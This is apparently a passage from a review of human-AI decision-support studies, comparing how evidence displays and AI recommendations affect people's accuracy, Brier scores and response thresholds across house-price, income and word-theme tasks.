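People who saw evidence about every option had significantly better Brier scores than the other groups and took about as long. But the researchers had chosen the 12 houses so that the program was wrong about half of them, which favours any design that makes people less likely to follow the program. If people behaved the same way with a program that was wrong less than about a quarter of the time, most of the extra predictions they rejected would be correct. Evidence can also mislead people on its own. For one house, the evidence pointed to a medium price, and everyone in a follow-up study who saw the evidence for all the options chose medium, although the correct answer was high.

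An independent test was less favourable. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. The group that could click to see evidence for and against had the worst average Brier score (lower is better), 0.23, and the group that saw only a recommendation had the best, 0.17. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The differences between the five groups were not significant, so the experiment does not show that evidence made estimates worse, but it gives no sign that evidence helped. Only 63% of those who had to click for the evidence looked at both sides every time. The program was also not much more accurate than unaided participants, which left it little room to help.

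In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked at the kinds of mistakes people made as well as how many. They asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, some got recommendations, with or without further information, from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who explored the evidence took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per judgement, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who got only a recommendation.

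The groups did differ in how much evidence they needed before saying yes. Benk and Miller measured this threshold as

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where H is the share of real themes a person accepts, F is the share of false ones she accepts, and Z converts each share into a position on the normal distribution. Someone who accepts 69% of real themes and 31% of false ones has a threshold of 0. Someone who accepts 84% and 50% has a threshold of −0.5. If real and false themes are equally common, the two people have almost the same accuracy, but the second makes many more false accusations and misses fewer real cases.

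Recommendations lowered the threshold by 0.19 to 0.34, depending on the design, while exploring the evidence had no significant effect. Participants who knew more about the task were just as susceptible, but they were members of the public, so this is weak evidence about professionals. Whether the shift is harmful depends on the task. People without AI help had a very cautious threshold of 1.16, and those who got recommendations were less cautious, but still cautious. That might be an improvement if people are missing too many real themes. In a criminal investigation, Benk and Miller's own example, it would mean more false accusations.
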